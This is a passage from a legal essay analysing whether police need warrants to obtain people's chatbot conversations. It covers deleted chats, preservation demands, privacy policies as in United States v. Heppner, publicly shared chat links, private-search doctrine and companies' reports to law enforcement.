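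The owner's best argument is that the provider promised to erase the chat, since neither *Abel* nor *Greenwood* involved such a promise. A prosecutor would reply that the promise has an exception for legal obligations. Stein suggested something similar about OpenAI's user agreement when he upheld the Times order. But the exception doesn't specify which demands create an obligation. If the Constitution requires a warrant for the chat, a subpoena does not oblige the provider to hand it over, so the exception cannot show that a subpoena is enough.

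*Greenwood* does help the prosecutor in one way. The police there also stopped the evidence from being destroyed, by asking the collector to keep Greenwood's bags apart from the rest of the garbage, and the Court saw nothing wrong with that. So even if the chat exists on day 60 only because the police intervened on day 10, the owner must show that it still had constitutional protection on day 10.

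The user's expectation of privacy in the chat probably survived deletion. On day 10 the company still held the chat, but it had agreed to destroy it and to keep outsiders away from it until then. Neither *Greenwood* nor *Scott* involved such an agreement. The user's position is weaker for copies that a provider openly keeps for years for its own use, such as flagged chats. Even then, the prosecutor's real argument is that the user shared the words with a company that has its own reasons for keeping them. That argument depends on the third-party doctrine, and the user's deletion of the chat does not strengthen it.

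### The user who never deletes

If deleting a chat counts as abandoning it, users might seem safer keeping all their chats. They can reopen saved chats at any time, which Gorsuch treated in *Chatrie* as a sign of ownership, and they haven't thrown anything away.

But a prosecutor could argue that someone who leaves a damaging conversation on a company's servers for three years, when they could have deleted it, does not seem very worried about who might see it. The prosecutor could also cite Justice Wecht, who counted regular deletion as a privacy precaution in *Kurtz*.

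If a court accepted both arguments, users would lose their privacy whether they kept a chat or deleted it. The arguments seem compatible only because they concern different things. Keeping a chat is evidence that the user still claims it, while deleting it is evidence that the user does not want others to read it. A user can both claim a chat and want it kept private, and neither act suggests that the user is willing to let the police read it.

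Keeping a chat is also weak evidence that the user does not care about privacy, because ChatGPT saves ordinary chats by default. Most people never clear out their email either, and the *Warshak* court did not ask whether Warshak had regularly cleared out his. A user who never deletes chats should therefore have at least as strong a claim as one who does. The claim is also simpler, because no court has to decide what the user meant by pressing delete.

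### The right to delete

The law professor Paul Ohm gave deletion a more positive role in *The Fourth Amendment Right to Delete* (2005), an article in the Harvard Law Review's online forum. He was replying to Orin Kerr, who had argued that police do not seize a computer file merely by copying it, because the owner still has the original.

Ohm answered that the owner still loses the power to destroy the information, which is part of owning it. Once the police have a copy, the information survives even if the owner erases the original. Ohm therefore thought that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures should protect people's ability to delete their data, whether or not the police have looked at it.

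Applied to chatbots, this reverses the trash argument. A user who deletes a chat would be exercising an owner's rights, and the government would interfere with those rights by preserving the chat.

Ohm's argument limits what the government may hold without a good reason. One objection is that nobody has a right to destroy evidence, and a suspect who does so to obstruct an investigation may commit a crime. If the restaurant owner set the fire, it seems strange for the Constitution to protect the attempt to hide it. But Ohm's argument does not require a right to obstruct justice. Police who have good reason to suspect someone can stop that person from destroying evidence while they ask for a warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court let officers keep a man out of his home for about two hours because they had probable cause to believe that he had marijuana there and would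 destroy it. The officers still had to justify the delay, and a right to delete would require a detective who freezes a chat to do the same.

### Whether a preservation demand is a seizure

Kerr later changed his mind about copying and applied his new view to section 2703(f) in *The Fourth Amendment Limits of Internet Content Preservation* (2021). He wrote that American investigators have providers copy and set aside hundreds of thousands of accounts every year, usually without telling the account holders.

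Kerr argues that a provider that copies an account because the government demands it is acting as the government's agent, and that the copying is a seizure because it takes away the user's control over what happens to the contents. The seizure must therefore be reasonable, which he says ordinarily means that the police need probable cause when they make the demand, or in some cases at least reasonable suspicion. He would let investigators freeze an account briefly while they prepare a warrant application, but not just in case they find grounds later.

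On this view, the detective needs a reason for the demand on day 10. A suspicious fire at a struggling restaurant might be enough to suspect the owner, but the detective would also need some basis for thinking the chatbot account held evidence. The 50 days between the demand and the warrant would be hard to defend as time spent on paperwork, especially compared with the two hours in *McArthur*.

The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022). Investigators had asked Yahoo and Facebook to preserve the accounts of Carsten Rosenow, whom they suspected of arranging to sexually abuse children in the Philippines. The court held that the requests were not a seizure because they applied only to what the companies already had, did not stop Rosenow from using his accounts, and gave the government no access to his data without further legal process. The court added that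 he had agreed to terms under which the companies would honor such requests.

These reasons are fairly persuasive for an account still in use. Rosenow could read his messages as before, and the government had not seen them. The reasons are much less persuasive for a deleted chat. The restaurant owner has already given up access, so it matters little that the demand does not affect it. The owner still expects the provider to finish erasing the chat, and the demand defeats that expectation. If police ordered a shredding contractor to hold a customer's bin for three months, few people would deny that the police had interfered with the customer's property, even though the customer had no plan to collect the papers.

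The court's point about consent is also weak, because a user who reads that a company obeys legal demands has not agreed that every demand is lawful.

A year after *Rosenow*, the Colorado Supreme Court treated copying as a seizure in *Seymour*, even though the user could still open his search history. That contradicts the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Rosenow*, which relied on the user's continued access. But a court could follow both decisions, because Google had given the Colorado police the data, while a preservation demand leaves it with the provider. The Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* only that the police had conducted a search, so that decision does not settle the matter.

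Kerr's argument applies less clearly to the Times order. The order interfered with far more people's deletions than any police demand, and most of those people were not suspected of anything. But courts have long required companies to keep documents for lawsuits, and Wang's order was meant to supply evidence to publishers, not to the police. A defendant whose chat survived because of the order would have trouble blaming the investigators, who had done nothing to preserve it.

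A ruling adopting Kerr's view would also matter most for deleted chats. If the restaurant owner had kept the chat, the warrant on day 60 would have produced it with or without the demand on day 10, so a judge would have little reason to suppress it. If the owner had deleted it, the police would have it only because of the demand. Even then, a judge might not suppress it. The detective would say that he relied in good faith on section 2703(f), as the officers in *Warshak* had relied on another part of the same Act, and in the western states he could also cite *Rosenow*.

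## United States v. Heppner: what privacy policies concede

Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that the restaurant owner abandoned the chat if the owner had agreed at sign-up that the provider could read it and give it to the authorities. Most chatbot users accept roughly similar terms. In February 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan relied on such terms to rule against a criminal defendant who had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

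### Thirty-one documents from a Dallas mansion

In October 2025 a grand jury charged Bradley Heppner, a corporate executive, with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. When FBI agents arrested him, they searched his home under a warrant and took documents and electronic devices. His lawyers told the government that about 31 of the documents recorded exchanges with Claude. Heppner had created these documents, which outlined what he might argue in his defense, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew that he was a target. He had typed in information from his lawyers and later shared the results with them, but the lawyers conceded that they hadn't told him to use Claude.

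The government set the documents aside, unread, until the court could decide whether they were privileged. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that they were not. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or provide legal advice, and Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner also invoked the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. That argument failed because he had acted on his own initiative and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

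Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential, relying on Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025. According to the policy, Anthropic collected users' prompts and Claude's replies, trained Claude on them, and could disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities." Rakoff thought this put users on notice that Anthropic might disclose their data even without a subpoena. He concluded that Heppner had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality" in what he told Claude.

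He also cited Judge Stein's order on the 20 million ChatGPT logs to support the view that users lack substantial privacy interests in chats they voluntarily give to a company. This citation makes the order sound harsher than it was, because Stein relied on safeguards to protect those interests.

### Privilege and the warrant requirement

*Heppner* is a ruling on privilege, and Rakoff did not decide whether police need a warrant to get a conversation log from a provider. He had no reason to, because the FBI had a warrant that Heppner's lawyers did not challenge, and the agents found the documents in Heppner's home without going to Anthropic.

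His phrase is easy to confuse with the *Katz* test. The law firm Steptoe says he found no reasonable expectation of *privacy*, and lists that position among the questions his opinion leaves unanswered. But privilege and the Fourth Amendment work differently. Privilege can keep evidence from prosecutors even when they have a valid warrant, so judges interpret it narrowly, and telling an outsider usually ends it. The Fourth Amendment only requires the police to justify a search, and it protects many things that were never privileged. If the restaurant owner wrote to a friend about the fire, the letter would not be privileged, but the police would need a warrant to open it in the mail.

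Some commentators had compared typing a prompt to using a word processor in the cloud. Rakoff replied that the comparison did not help Heppner, because using a word processor isn't privileged either. But the comparison helps users a good deal under the Fourth Amendment, since Justice Kagan assumed in *Chatrie* that people reasonably expect privacy in documents they store with Google.

The ruling has critics even on privilege. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call it flawed and say that, under its reasoning, a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege.

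On February 10, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Judge Anthony Patti (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, took a different view of chatbots in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti denied the request because it was late and he thought the material was irrelevant or nearly so. He also held that the work-product doctrine protected the material. Using ChatGPT had not waived that protection, because a waiver requires disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to get it to one. He added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons," even if they have administrators in the background.

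The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who had not asked for his research. Work-product protection also survives many disclosures that would end attorney-client privilege.

*Warner* is the more useful comparison for police access to chats. Patti asked whether the other side was likely to see the material, and in a Fourth Amendment case the other side is the government. A user can let a company process a chat without letting the police read it. But calling ChatGPT a tool does not rule out the third-party doctrine, because *Smith* applied that doctrine to phone numbers processed by automatic switches.

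### Accepting the terms as exposure

A prosecutor could still base a Fourth Amendment argument on the policy that Rakoff quoted. The argument would be that the user knowingly exposed the chats by agreeing that the company may review them, train on them and disclose them to the authorities.

Some courts have accepted arguments like this. In *Commonwealth v. Dunkins* (2021), police at a private college identified a student as a robber from a list of accounts connected to the dormitory's Wi-Fi. Under the college's computer policy, students were not to expect privacy in any data on its network. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the student had given up any privacy in the connection records by accepting the policy and logging on. Kerr (2024), in *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights*, found that most recent decisions gave company terms a similar effect, although the judges usually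 had another ground for ruling against the defendant.

Federal appeals courts have since been more protective. *Warshak* had left open whether a sufficiently sweeping agreement could defeat a user's privacy, and Judge Reena Raggi (2024) also left that question open in *United States v. Maher*. Google's software had flagged a file that Ryan Maher emailed to himself, and police opened it without a warrant. Google's terms said that the company "may review content" to see whether it was illegal, but added, "please don't assume that we do." Raggi held that such qualified language did not end Maher's privacy against the government, but the evidence stayed in the case because the police had acted in good faith.

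Under *Maher*, chatbot users could still lose Fourth Amendment protection if a provider changes the wording of its policy. Two defense lawyers, Anello and Albert (2026), warn in *Can an ISP's Terms of Service Defeat Fourth Amendment Protections?* that a policy saying the provider "will audit, inspect, and monitor" everything might remove that protection even in the courts that have favored users. A chatbot company that checks every conversation for dangerous requests, and honestly says so, could then perversely leave its users with less protection from warrantless searches than a company with a vaguer policy.

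Judge Stephanie Thacker (2026), in *United States v. Lowers*, gave a better reason for the same result. She accepted that Google's warning reduced a user's privacy in his Google Drive files "to some degree." But, like Judge Boggs in *Warshak*, she compared him to a hotel guest, who expects the housekeeper but not the police. Her argument depends on who is looking, so it works whether the company says "may" or "will." (Lowers lost anyway, because the evidence at issue was too remote from the illegal search.)

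### Private contracts and public rights

Kerr's argument goes further than any of these rulings. He reasons that Fourth Amendment rights are rights against the government, whereas terms of service divide risks between a company and its customer. In *Byrd v. United States* (2018), police found heroin in a rental car driven by someone the rental contract did not authorize to drive it. The Supreme Court held that breaking the contract did not by itself end the driver's expectation of privacy.

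Kerr thinks many courts were wrong to rely on cases about government employees. When a public agency warns its staff that it will monitor their computers, the warning comes from the government itself, whereas the same notice from a private company describes only what the company may do.

He also doubts that clicking "I agree" shows what users want. Researchers invented a social network whose terms required users to hand over their first-born child, and about 93 percent of participants accepted.

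The obvious objection is that the *Katz* test concerns expectations, so a clear warning should affect what people can reasonably expect. Kerr replies that courts should look at how people and companies actually behave, and that the terms are at most evidence of this. His reply is persuasive for boilerplate that nobody reads, but less so for a short notice above the chat box saying that staff read every conversation, which users would see and probably believe. Even then, *Lowers* suggests that expecting staff to look is different from expecting the police to look.

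Kerr's rule has a drawback for users, because he thinks private agreements cannot create Fourth Amendment rights either. Under his rule, the restaurant owner could not base a constitutional claim on a provider's promise to insist on a warrant. Justice Gorsuch's property theory in *Chatrie* would give such promises more weight.

### When the provider closes the account

Companies also close the accounts of users who violate their terms. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2017), a federal judge in Kansas held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his AOL email after AOL closed his account for breaking its rules. EFF describes a similar case, *United States v. Wilson*, in which Google shut down an email account and the trial judge reasoned that the Fourth Amendment stops applying once a user violates the provider's terms.

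The *Wilson* judge's version is too broad, because providers ban so many things that millions of people could lose their rights without knowing it. Courts have refused to treat tenants this way. In a 2009 case that Kerr discusses, the government argued that a man staying in his uncle's apartment had no privacy rights there because of drug dealing, unpaid rent and a ban on extra occupants. The Sixth Circuit held that a landlord's power to evict someone does not end that person's privacy rights until the landlord uses that power.

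*Ackerman* is harder to dismiss, because AOL had used its power to suspend the account. The Ninth Circuit ruled against a hotel guest who had paid with a dead woman's credit card, but only because the hotel had already locked him out and taken steps to repossess the room. Kerr leaves open whether suspending an account could have the same effect as an eviction.

Suppose the provider had banned the restaurant owner for asking about arson. A prosecutor would cite *Ackerman*, and could add that the owner no longer had access to the chat. But evicting a tenant doesn't give a landlord the right to let the police read letters left in the room, even though the landlord gets the room back. The owner also didn't choose to leave, so "abandonment" describes the ban poorly.

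*Ackerman* also rests on weak authority. Kerr traces its reasoning to the trial court's decision in *Wilson*, which relied on cases about public universities and a federal agency. The Ninth Circuit reversed *Wilson* in 2021, though it did not expressly discuss the terms of service.

### The terms as consent to a search

The best case against Kerr rests on users' consent rather than their expectations. In *United States v. Blocker*, Judge Frank Easterbrook (2026) wrote that a man had consented to a search of his files by accepting the terms of Dropbox, an online storage company. Easterbrook was writing for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The terms let Dropbox examine files for illegal use and disclose information for five purposes, including answering legal process or an "appropriate government request."

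Easterbrook pointed out that consent does not require giving up all privacy. A driver who lets an officer open the trunk can still keep the neighbors out of it. He thought the word "may" made no difference, because someone who tells the police "You may search my house" has consented whether or not they go in. He also thought it didn't matter that few people read the terms. Customers lose warranty claims and the right to sue in court through fine print they never read, and he saw no reason to interpret this contract differently.

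He is right about "may," which is a weak basis for a constitutional rule. But his house example assumes that the owner is speaking to the police, while a Dropbox customer is speaking to Dropbox. As Kerr notes, the Supreme Court has held that a hotel clerk cannot consent to a police search of a guest's room, although hotel staff may enter it. Easterbrook himself wrote a 2023 decision holding that a man who rented an apartment under a false name kept his right to privacy there, even though the landlord had let federal agents in.

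*Blocker* also began when a company searched its own servers and reported what it found, whereas the detective in the restaurant case wants to compel a provider that has reported nothing. A court could accept everything Easterbrook wrote about Dropbox's inspections and still doubt that a subpoena is an "appropriate" request for the contents of a chat.

The Supreme Court's docket in *Blocker v. United States* (2026) shows that Justice Barrett gave Blocker until October 2, 2026 to ask the Court to review the decision.

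### Testing the argument against Chatrie

In May 2026, while *Chatrie* was pending, Easterbrook wrote that the case might affect the question of consent. Justice Alito, dissenting, relied on Google's warning that it might share data with law enforcement, but the majority still found a search. A similar warning in a chatbot's policy should therefore not be enough to show that its users have no reasonable expectation of privacy.

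Google read its own terms differently from Alito. In a brief to the Court, Google (2026) argued that the terms protect users' privacy, including from unlawful government intrusion.

*Chatrie* undermines *Blocker* less, because consent can make a search lawful without a warrant. A court in Illinois could therefore accept *Chatrie* and still hold that a chatbot user had consented. But the court would have trouble explaining why accepting a company's terms amounts to consent to a police search if turning on Location History did not count as sharing the data.

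### Business accounts and training settings

The type of account may matter a lot for privilege. An article in the National Law Review says *Heppner* depended on consumer terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, so changing either would change the analysis. But Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) says the reasoning extends to some business-grade services.

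A business contract that forbids training and limits disclosure strengthens the user's Fourth Amendment claim, but a consumer should not need one. The bigger difference is that a business account involves an employer. In *Mancusi v. DeForte* (1968), state officials searched an office that a union official shared with colleagues. The Supreme Court held that he could still expect privacy from the state officials, but it assumed that his union superiors could have permitted the search. Similarly, if a cook used the restaurant's business account, the owner might be able to let the detective read the cook's chats. A city employee would be worse off, because the city's own monitoring policy could defeat the employee's claim.

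Turning training off would have removed one of the facts that Rakoff relied on, but not the clause about disclosure to the authorities. Opting out is useful evidence that a user wanted privacy. Leaving training on is only weak evidence that they didn't, since many people never open the settings. Training does create a small risk that a model could repeat a chat to a stranger, as the Times alleges ChatGPT repeated its articles. A prosecutor might argue that this exposes the chat to the public, but taking a small risk of a leak is not the same as publishing the chat.

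### Human reviewers and plug-ins

Human review is the best factual argument for exposure, because someone at the company may read the chat. The hotel comparison mostly answers it, since guests keep their Fourth Amendment protection even though housekeepers enter their rooms. Human review could still matter if the police ask the company to consent to a search. For one person to consent to a search of another's things, courts require "mutual use" and joint access or control for most purposes. A reviewer who reads a sample of chats to check for errors does not share the account as a roommate shares a kitchen. Kerr considers it unsettled whether providers can ever consent to a search of what users write, but he thinks the answer should depend on how providers handle that material rather than on their terms.

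Plug-ins, which let a chatbot send part of a conversation to another company's service, complicate the question because they create more copies. What the other company does with the words matters more than the number of companies, which should not matter by itself, since letters and emails also pass through several hands. If the owner connects the chatbot to an online drive, that company is storing papers, much as Google does. If the owner tells the chatbot to order two gas cans from a store, the store is a party to a sale, and its record of the order is like the bank records in *Miller*. The police could probably get that record without a warrant. They should still need one for the conversation in which the owner explained what the cans were for, unless the plug-in sent the explanation to the store with the order.

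## Chats made public by users or reported by companies

In the summer of 2025, anyone could use Google to find and read thousands of other people's ChatGPT conversations. A detective who found one didn't need a warrant, a subpoena or OpenAI's help to read it. Police can also get a chat without demanding it if the provider chooses to report the user. In both situations, someone other than the police disclosed the chat, so the user's lawyer has to argue about the extent of the disclosure and who made it.

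### What the share buttons told users

ChatGPT's Share button copies a conversation to a web page and gives the user a link to send to other people. In 2025 OpenAI added a box labeled "Make this chat discoverable." Users had to create the link and then tick the box, according to *OpenAI Pulls ‘Make Chat Discoverable’ Feature from ChatGPT to Safeguard Privacy* (Constantinescu, 2025). Smaller, lighter text below the box warned that the chat could appear in search results, according to a press report quoted in *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (David, 2025). Google indexed more than 4,500 of these chats, according to *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025). *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) later put the number at almost 100,000. OpenAI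 removed the option soon after adding it, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

When Grok users pressed Share, xAI, without warning them, published the link on its website and left it open to search engines, which indexed more than 370,000 chats. These included medical questions and at least one password. Forbes contacted two of the users, and neither had known that the chats were public.

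Meta's AI app had a public "Discover" feed of users' prompts. According to heise online's *Meta AI users publish their requests*, users had to choose to post, and the app apparently warned them that posts would be public. Many posted medical and other personal details anyway. The Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025) blamed the app's design, which lacked the usual signs that something is about to become public.

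In July 2026, Reddit users found that a search phrase brought up a long list of shared Claude chats. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines a directory of these links and that nobody can guess them. It also said that people who share a conversation are making it publicly accessible.

### Whether sharing a link is knowing exposure

Someone who read Meta's warning and posted a prompt knowingly exposed it to the public, so under *Katz* the Fourth Amendment does not protect it. A ChatGPT user who ticked the box probably did the same, since the warning was on the screen, though a defense lawyer could use its small print to argue otherwise. In *Chatrie*, Justice Kagan gave little weight to consent that Google had obtained without telling users the most important fact, but OpenAI did tell its users.

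A Grok user who sent a link to one friend is in a much better position than one who published the chat. The friend could have shown the chat to the police, and the user could not have objected, but sharing it with a friend does not make it public. An address that nobody can guess helps keep out people who were not given the link.

A prosecutor would answer that the detective only searched Google and saw what any stranger could have seen, as with the trash bags in *Greenwood*. But Justice White relied on what everybody supposedly knows about curbside trash, and in August 2025 hardly anybody knew that search engines were collecting Grok links. The contrast with trash weakens with every news story about a leak, as more people learn that chats can become public. The *Katz* test therefore allows each company's mistake to reduce the privacy of the next company's users, which would be a perverse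 result.

Courts would probably side with the detective even if the user had shared the chat by mistake, because it was already public and the police did nothing to make it so. Even Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Greenwood*, would have let officers look at trash that a scavenger had already spilled, though not open the other bags. A shared link shows only a snapshot of one conversation, so the police would still need legal process for everything else in the account.

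### What the police may do after a private search

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government and its agents, so a company employee who reads a user's chat and calls the police has not violated it, even if the user objects.

Under the private-search doctrine, the police can then look at what the employee saw. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express workers opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents, who looked inside without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the agents' inspection was not a search, because they learned nothing the workers had not already learned. In *United States v. Johnson* (2026), the D.C. Circuit quoted the Court's observation that there was "a virtual certainty that nothing else of significance was in the package."

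Its limit is that police may repeat a private search but not expand it without a warrant. This comes from an earlier case, *Walter v. United States* (1980), in which a carrier delivered boxes of films to the wrong business. The employees opened the boxes and saw explicit descriptions on the labels, but they didn't watch the films. FBI agents watched them without a warrant, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the government.

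Companies now do much of their searching with software, which makes it hard to say what they have examined. Google computes a hash, a short string of characters that identifies a file, and compares it with the hashes of images that its staff have already identified as child sexual abuse material. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the software matched four email attachments, and Google reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established. Nobody at Google or NCMEC had opened the attachments when an officer in San Diego viewed them without a warrant. He used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The court held that the officer's search went beyond Google's.

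The government argued in *Maher* that a Google employee had effectively seen the image already, in another person's file. Judge Raggi answered that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. Maher could not have objected to a search of that person's file, so he did not lose his rights in his own file when an employee looked at the other one. The investigator also learned what the picture showed, whereas Google could report only that two hashes matched. Raggi thought the match might well have been enough to get a warrant.

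The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree, and let police open a file that exactly matches one a company's employee has viewed. In July 2026, in *United States v. Brillhart*, the Eleventh Circuit (2026) held that an automated match was itself a private search. That left three appeals courts on each side, because the Fourth Circuit had already joined the Second and Ninth in *Lowers*. Later that month, the D.C. Circuit declined to choose between the two sides. Google's video software can flag a file that matches only in part, and the D.C. Circuit's judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match.

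*Wilson* and *Maher* are more persuasive, because police know only what a file probably contains from a match and have to open it to be sure. The disagreement may matter less for chats than for images. Even the courts that favor the police rely on somebody having seen an identical file, and a typed conversation is nearly always new. The software that flags it only estimates whether the words break a rule. Officers who opened a chat without a warrant when only software had examined it would have trouble defending the search under either line of cases.

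Police can generally read, without a warrant, whatever a company employee has already read. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag conversations and trained staff who then read them in context. If a reviewer had read only a restaurant owner's question about fire investigators, a detective would still need a warrant to read the owner's chat from last year about a divorce.

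### Emergencies and child-abuse reports

If the Stored Communications Act covers a chatbot, the provider can voluntarily disclose a chat only under an exception in section 2702. One exception applies when the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider may then hand over communications relating to the emergency, but it doesn't have to, even if the police ask.

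The owner's question about fire investigators would not qualify, because it threatens nobody and the fire is already out when the detective takes an interest. A message announcing that the restaurant would burn that night with a cook asleep upstairs plainly would qualify. Another exception covers evidence of a crime that a provider came across inadvertently, though it is hard to call a discovery inadvertent when the company scans for such evidence.

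A provider that actually knows of child sexual abuse material must report it to NCMEC, which passes the reports to the police. Section 2702 lets the provider include the contents of communications in its report. OpenAI says its reports may contain the illegal material and information about the user.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of these reports for the first half of 2026. In the same six months the company received 146 government requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. That is far more than the 71 requests it received in the second half of 2024, but OpenAI still sent more than 800 child-abuse reports for every request for content. (Several reports can concern the same user.)

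In November 2026 OpenAI released a new image classifier, software that can flag new abuse images, including AI-generated ones. It also said ChatGPT would interrupt people looking for such material and pause their access for 24 hours, and that it might report repeat violators to the authorities. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at one company testing the classifier confirmed 72 percent of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material. That rate should be ample for a warrant, but it is well below the near certainty in *Jacobsen*.

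### Tumbler Ridge

Companies have mostly set their own rules for reporting threats of violence. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar murdered eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's software had flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence, and employees had reviewed them. Some wanted to alert the Canadian police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. The company considered doing so but found no "credible and imminent planning," which was its threshold, according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI discovered Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public, and then told the police about it.

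Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would now report the original account. Several months before the letter, OpenAI had begun revising its criteria so that it could report an account even if the user had not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack. At the request of Canadian ministers, it also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

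OpenAI also changed its published policy. In an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, the company said that it "may" refer imminent threats of serious physical harm against others to police, and that it was not referring cases of self-harm. Since April 2026, its policy has been to notify police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than the number of government requests for content in the previous six months, so when a user's chats reach the police, the company may well have reported them without a police request. OpenAI did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised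 a fuller report in early 2027.

OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer in Brazil whose chats allegedly contained plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI told the Brazilian government. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI passed on only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked the replies, which could show whether he was planning a crime or, for example, writing a story.

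In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to notify the authorities about Van Rootselaar's chats, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). Giansante argues that legislators should set the threshold for reporting chats, as they do for banks that must report suspected money laundering. Her argument has force because a company that misjudges a threat is now held mainly to its own policy. But a duty that punished only missed threats would give companies a strong incentive to report harmless people too.

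### When a company becomes the government's agent

A search by a company stops being private if the company is acting for the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to drug and alcohol tests that federal rules allowed but did not require railroads to give their workers. The Court's reasons were that the government had removed the legal barriers to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests and sought to share the results.

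Congress has been careful not to turn providers' scans for child-abuse material into government searches. The statute requires providers to report the material they find, but not to look for it. In *Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit relied on that difference when it held that Yahoo and Facebook had searched a user's accounts as private companies, for their own business reasons. The distinction is weaker than it sounds, since a company that scans knows it will have to report any such material it finds. It also helps prosecutors, because if Congress ordered companies to scan every chat, defendants could argue that each scan was a warrantless government search and ask judges to suppress the results.

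In 2016 Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote in *Ackerman* that NCMEC was a government entity or at least the government's agent. OpenAI built its new classifier with NCMEC's help, so a defense lawyer could argue that the government took part in the scanning. That help alone probably doesn't make the scanning a government search, because OpenAI chose to run the classifier and has its own reasons to keep child sexual abuse images off its service.

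Government pressure on companies to report violent users is harder to classify. The ministers who pressed OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge were Canadian, and the Fourth Amendment does not generally restrain foreign governments. An American law requiring companies to report threats they had already found would resemble the child-abuse statute. A law penalizing companies for failing to find threats would be much closer to *Skinner*, even if it did not mention scanning.

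A company most clearly acts for the government when police ask it to search one person's chats. If the detective phoned the provider and asked an employee to look through the restaurant owner's chats, an employee who agreed would be searching on the government's behalf, and *Jacobsen* would not apply. The same is true when police ask for chats in an emergency. Section 2702 may allow the company to hand them over, but the officers would still need an emergency serious enough to excuse them from getting a warrant.
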